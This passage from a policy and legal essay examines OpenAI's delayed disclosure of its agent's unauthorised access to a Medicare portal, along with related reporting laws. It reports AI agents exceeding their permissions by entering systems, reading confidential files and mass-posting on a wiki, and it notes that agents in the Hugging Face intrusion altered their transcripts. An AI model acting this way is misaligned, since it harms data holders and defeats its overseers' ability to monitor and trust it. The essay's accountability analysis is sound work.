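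For up to 54 of the 83 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, so the complaint about that period is about monitoring. It then knew for at least 29 days without disclosing the incident, which is a separate failure. The split is approximate because the tabled documents show only that the record existed by 12 August. If OpenAI's staff found the incident earlier, the silence was longer.

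The government was also slow, though less so than OpenAI. Two weeks between the email and the announcement is reasonable for an agency that had to confirm and fix a flaw first. It is harder to see why the Prime Minister's office had to wait nine days. Government agencies also usually take about as long to report data breaches as OpenAI did, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026). The comparison is rough, but it makes the government's indignation a little less persuasive.

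### What the email said

The five-paragraph emailed notice described the flaw, named an affected page and a report file, listed what the model had reached, and offered supporting evidence. This was fairly useful for a technician who had to find the flaw. Guardian Australia later reported, as Bot Mutiny noted, that OpenAI had used AI to help write the notice, which is embarrassing but matters less than what it contained.

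The email called the matter a "security vulnerability", which may explain the choice of inbox. Security researchers follow a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days), and publishes only afterwards. Public inboxes like the one at Services Australia exist for such people. But OpenAI was more than a finder, because its agent had already used the flaw to get in, so it should have contacted someone in charge directly.

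OpenAI's later statement, which Gibson reproduces at length, contradicts the notice on whether the agent obtained credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or its staff may have used the word in two senses. The difference matters because an agency told that nobody took its passwords has less reason to change them quickly.

It also weakens OpenAI's explanation for the delay. Kwon told the parliamentary committee that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. After at least 29 days of trying, it sent a notice that it would have to correct. A short email in mid-August, followed by corrections, would have left Services Australia better informed at every stage. Kwon conceded at the hearing that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age.

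Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a public inbox, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). In a November media release, the government called the disclosure "inadequate". Richard Marles, acting prime minister at the time, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said that Altman did not mention the matter. Nobody has shown that Altman knew about it by then, but if he did, he could have told Marles in person, which would have been far better than using the inbox.

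The other three public bodies waited at least as long. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day of Albanese's press conference. The last case was less urgent, since OpenAI says that attempts to get past the institute's access controls failed, but staff there could have used those weeks to check for themselves.

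In its apology, OpenAI wrote that it "should have handled our response better". It promised a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, which is due to propose better rules for reporting such incidents before the end of 2026. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that Albanese was by then calling the company "constructive and open". OpenAI knows more about these incidents than anyone, so its help is worth having, but a government should be careful about letting a company convene the people who propose that company's reporting duties.

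### Organisations that had noticed nothing

Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. It seems to be common for organisations to miss such breaches. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered had noticed nothing.

Anthropic was quicker once it started looking, and published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had far more runs to review, but a company can tell an agency about one run before it finishes reviewing billions of others.

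The reports from India follow the same pattern but give far less detail. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) describes agents under evaluation that read confidential files at several businesses. None of the businesses detected the access, and the model providers disclosed it voluntarily. The report doesn't name the businesses or the providers, or say when the incidents happened. If the report is accurate, the disclosure allowed the affected businesses to repair their systems but gave other firms almost no information they could use.

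Hugging Face is the exception, since it detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. A company that hosts software for AI developers probably watches its servers more closely than a statistics office does.

These few cases show that the developer often holds the only record anyone is likely to read. Its decision whether to disclose an intrusion therefore matters much more than a burglar's, because a burglary victim can usually see signs of the break-in. The cases can't show how often victims fail to notice, since nobody can count the intrusions that neither side has found or admitted.

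OpenAI has not always disclosed incidents before the press reported them. Its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, which they used as a message board. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that the company accepted that such incidents called for more openness. When OpenAI said this on 5 September, its security team had known about the Medicare access for more than three weeks and had not yet told Services Australia.

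According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as an instance of misalignment, like others it had already shared, and the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation. The distinction between misalignment and a security incident may be useful to researchers inside the company, but it makes no difference to the owner of a wiki with 18,000 unwanted posts.

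### What a notice does to responsibility

A notice cannot make the earlier access authorised. A court considers whether someone had permission at the time of entry, so what Services Australia learned later doesn't change what it had agreed to in June.

An American case tested a similar question. In 2016 two hackers took data on about 57 million of Uber's riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report flaws, and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's head of security, was later tried for concealing the hack and argued that the agreement had authorised the access retrospectively. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in United States v. Sullivan (2025). An apologetic email, which lacks even the victim's agreement, can't authorise an intrusion retrospectively either.

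A notice is most useful for limiting harm. The flaw in the Medicare portal stayed open until Services Australia acted on the email. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about. Nobody has reported that a criminal used it in that time. If one had, Services Australia would have a much stronger civil claim, because it could point to a real loss and to OpenAI's knowledge of the danger.

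Disclosing promptly is also evidence of good faith, and courts can reward it. Under the US sentencing guidelines for organisations, a company gets a lower fine if it reports its own offence before the authorities are about to find out, does so reasonably soon after learning of it, cooperates and accepts responsibility. OpenAI would have a strong case on the first condition, since no outsider had connected it with the portal, but a prosecutor might dispute whether 29 days was reasonably soon. The reduction applies only if there was an offence, which is doubtful for the same reasons that intent is so hard to prove.

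But a notice is also an admission. OpenAI's email told the Australian government whose agent it was, which investigators otherwise struggle to establish. The email does not prove what anyone at the company intended or knew in June. After the internal record of 12 August, however, the company could no longer call this kind of behaviour a surprise. If an OpenAI agent on an ordinary research task got into another organisation's files in late August, that organisation's lawyers would begin with that record.

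### When silence is a wrong of its own

Sullivan was convicted of obstructing a federal investigation into Uber's security and of concealing a felony, and neither charge required involvement in the hack. OpenAI's conduct was much less serious. No authority was investigating the Medicare access in August, and the company eventually disclosed it. Under American law, concealing someone's crime requires an active step to hide it, not just silence.

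English criminal law goes a little further when a person has created the danger. In R v Miller (1983), a man fell asleep in a house with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally started the fire and done nothing about it once he knew.

The principle fits the Medicare case only partly. Unauthorised access ends when the visitor leaves, whereas a fire goes on burning, so later silence does not continue the offence. OpenAI also did not create the flaw. A stranger who happened to notice it would have little duty to tell the system's owner. But OpenAI has more of a duty, whatever the criminal law requires, because it learned of the flaw only through its own agent's access.

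It therefore makes sense to judge the access and the delay separately. The access was unplanned and did little harm, but people chose to delay when they knew enough of the facts, and they could have decided differently on any of 29 days.

### Who has a legal duty to report

Most data breach laws require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. This makes sense for ordinary hacking, because criminals are unlikely to report themselves, but it works poorly when the intruder is a known company that could make the report.

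Australia's scheme requires an organisation to notify the people affected and the privacy regulator when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives a controller 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Neither law would have required OpenAI, as the intruder, to notify anyone, and on the published evidence Services Australia didn't have to either, because the agent reached no personal information.

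Newer laws do bind AI developers, but they are aimed at disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers deaths or injuries after a loss of control or a theft of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare access injured no one, caused far less than a billion dollars of damage and involved no reported deception. The Hugging Face intrusion is more likely to qualify, because agents altered their transcripts.

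New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours but largely borrows California's definitions. It takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act and the code probably would not cover an unreleased model entering a statistics website in Australia.

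| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Does it cover the Medicare access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: notifiable data breaches | Holder of the personal information | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess | No, without personal information |
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation | Controller of the personal data | 72 hours | No |
| California: SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days | Almost certainly not |
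| New York: RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | No, not yet in force |
| EU: AI Act | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Probably not |

So OpenAI may have had no statutory duty to tell anyone. It was also unclear whether OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion to federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked, and neither OpenAI nor the White House had answered by publication.

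Researchers have proposed lower thresholds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition that includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Medicare access easily fits this definition, since the same behaviour on a server with patient records would have been serious. However, OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations, and a regulator that received a report of every odd request from every agent would soon have too many to read.

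*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that developers define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The proposal copies features of American rules for civil aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biological research. Advance definitions would stop a company from deciding after the event that a break-in was merely misalignment. But a developer that writes its own definitions will be tempted to make them narrow, so the agency would need the power to reject them.

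A simple rule could require a developer to report whenever its agent obtains non-public data, or runs commands, on a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. In the cases so far, the developer would have to report the Medicare access but not most of the agents' visits to public web pages.

### The policy on good-faith research

A company that reports a flaw might hope to be treated like a security researcher. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security.

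Cuthbert would have had a decent argument if he had been an American in 2022. OpenAI would not, because its agent was looking for a figure for spending on skin medicines, and the word "solely" excludes a flaw that someone discovers while looking for something else. Reporting the flaw afterwards does not change the purpose of the access. The Hugging Face agents were in a security test, but they were supposed to attack practice programs and were not trying to make Hugging Face safer.

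The WorkOS researcher is a closer case, because the work was meant to test for weaknesses. But WorkOS was apparently not the system being tested, and copying customer records in bulk does not look like a method designed to avoid harm.

The policy is also only guidance for federal prosecutors. It gives nobody a legal right, so it can't stop a victim from suing, and it has no effect in Australia. A version for AI developers would instead have to protect a report that is prompt and complete, made by a company that was never researching the victim's security.

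### Australia's recommendations on reporting

Australia was considering reporting rules before the Medicare incident became public. In *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, cmwlsn (2026) wrote on 18 September that proposed national standards might require companies to report such incidents. According to the chronology in the tabled documents, the Prime Minister's office had not yet heard about the Medicare access.

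When PM&C, the Prime Minister's department, set up the rapid review six days later, it asked for advice on reporting obligations, thresholds and pathways, and on what AI firms should have to tell the government. The review's Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It expressly includes both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, so a company could not avoid reporting by choosing the milder label, as OpenAI did with the wiki. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. It also doesn't specify a threshold or the number of days for reporting.

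OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. There is no reason to think they were insincere. A company that voluntarily discloses its incidents looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet, and requiring both to report would remove that disadvantage.

Recommendation 4 is that the government explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting those who report with rules like Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict what officials can do with information that an organisation volunteers about a cyber incident, so that it can ask the government for help without giving a regulator the evidence for a case against it. A regulator can still gather the same facts with its own powers, so the rules do not provide immunity.

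The existing protections are mainly for organisations that have suffered an incident. Extending them to the company whose agent caused the incident would be a considerable change. A hospital that reports a break-in deserves sympathy, but it is less obvious that the developer of the intruding agent does. The practical argument for protecting developers is that, if victims usually notice nothing, the government will learn about these incidents only from developers.

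### Punishing incidents without punishing reports

A company that finds an embarrassing record in its files can report it and accept a penalty, or say nothing and hope nobody finds out. Suppose the penalty for a reported incident is $1 million and outsiders would discover one unreported incident in ten. A company that cares only about money will report if the penalty it faces if it is caught concealing an incident is more than $10 million, because the expected penalty for concealment is then more than $1 million. If outsiders would discover only one in a hundred, that penalty has to exceed $100 million.

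Real companies also care about their reputations and their staff, some of whom talk to news organisations such as Reuters. But the arithmetic shows why raising penalties for the incident itself, as the proposed failure-to-prevent offence would, can encourage companies to conceal it unless the penalty for concealment rises by much more.

A government can also make discovery more likely. Signed requests would let data holders see whose agents had visited them. Outside evaluators with access to a developer's records would also help, as would employees who can safely complain. These measures are probably better than enormous fines, since they also help find incidents the developer has missed.

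Praise is an easier incentive to offer and may encourage disclosure. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by its own agents, Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) commended the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI for their openness. A company that expects only lawsuits after a candid report will be more guarded in the next one. California's scorn for the blog posts that OpenAI supplied may be deserved, but other companies will have noticed it and may disclose less as a result.

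If reporting an incident removed all liability, a developer could run careless tests and avoid penalties by sending notices afterwards, leaving the data holders to pay for the repairs. It seems better to protect the report but still hold the developer responsible for its conduct. The regulator could not use the developer's own notice as evidence, but could still examine how the developer had set up the run, and could separately penalise a late or misleading notice.

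American aviation has worked roughly this way since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule can report it to a system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator can still find a violation, but it generally waives the fine or suspension. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The pilot must also send the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, a deadline OpenAI would have missed by at least 19 days.
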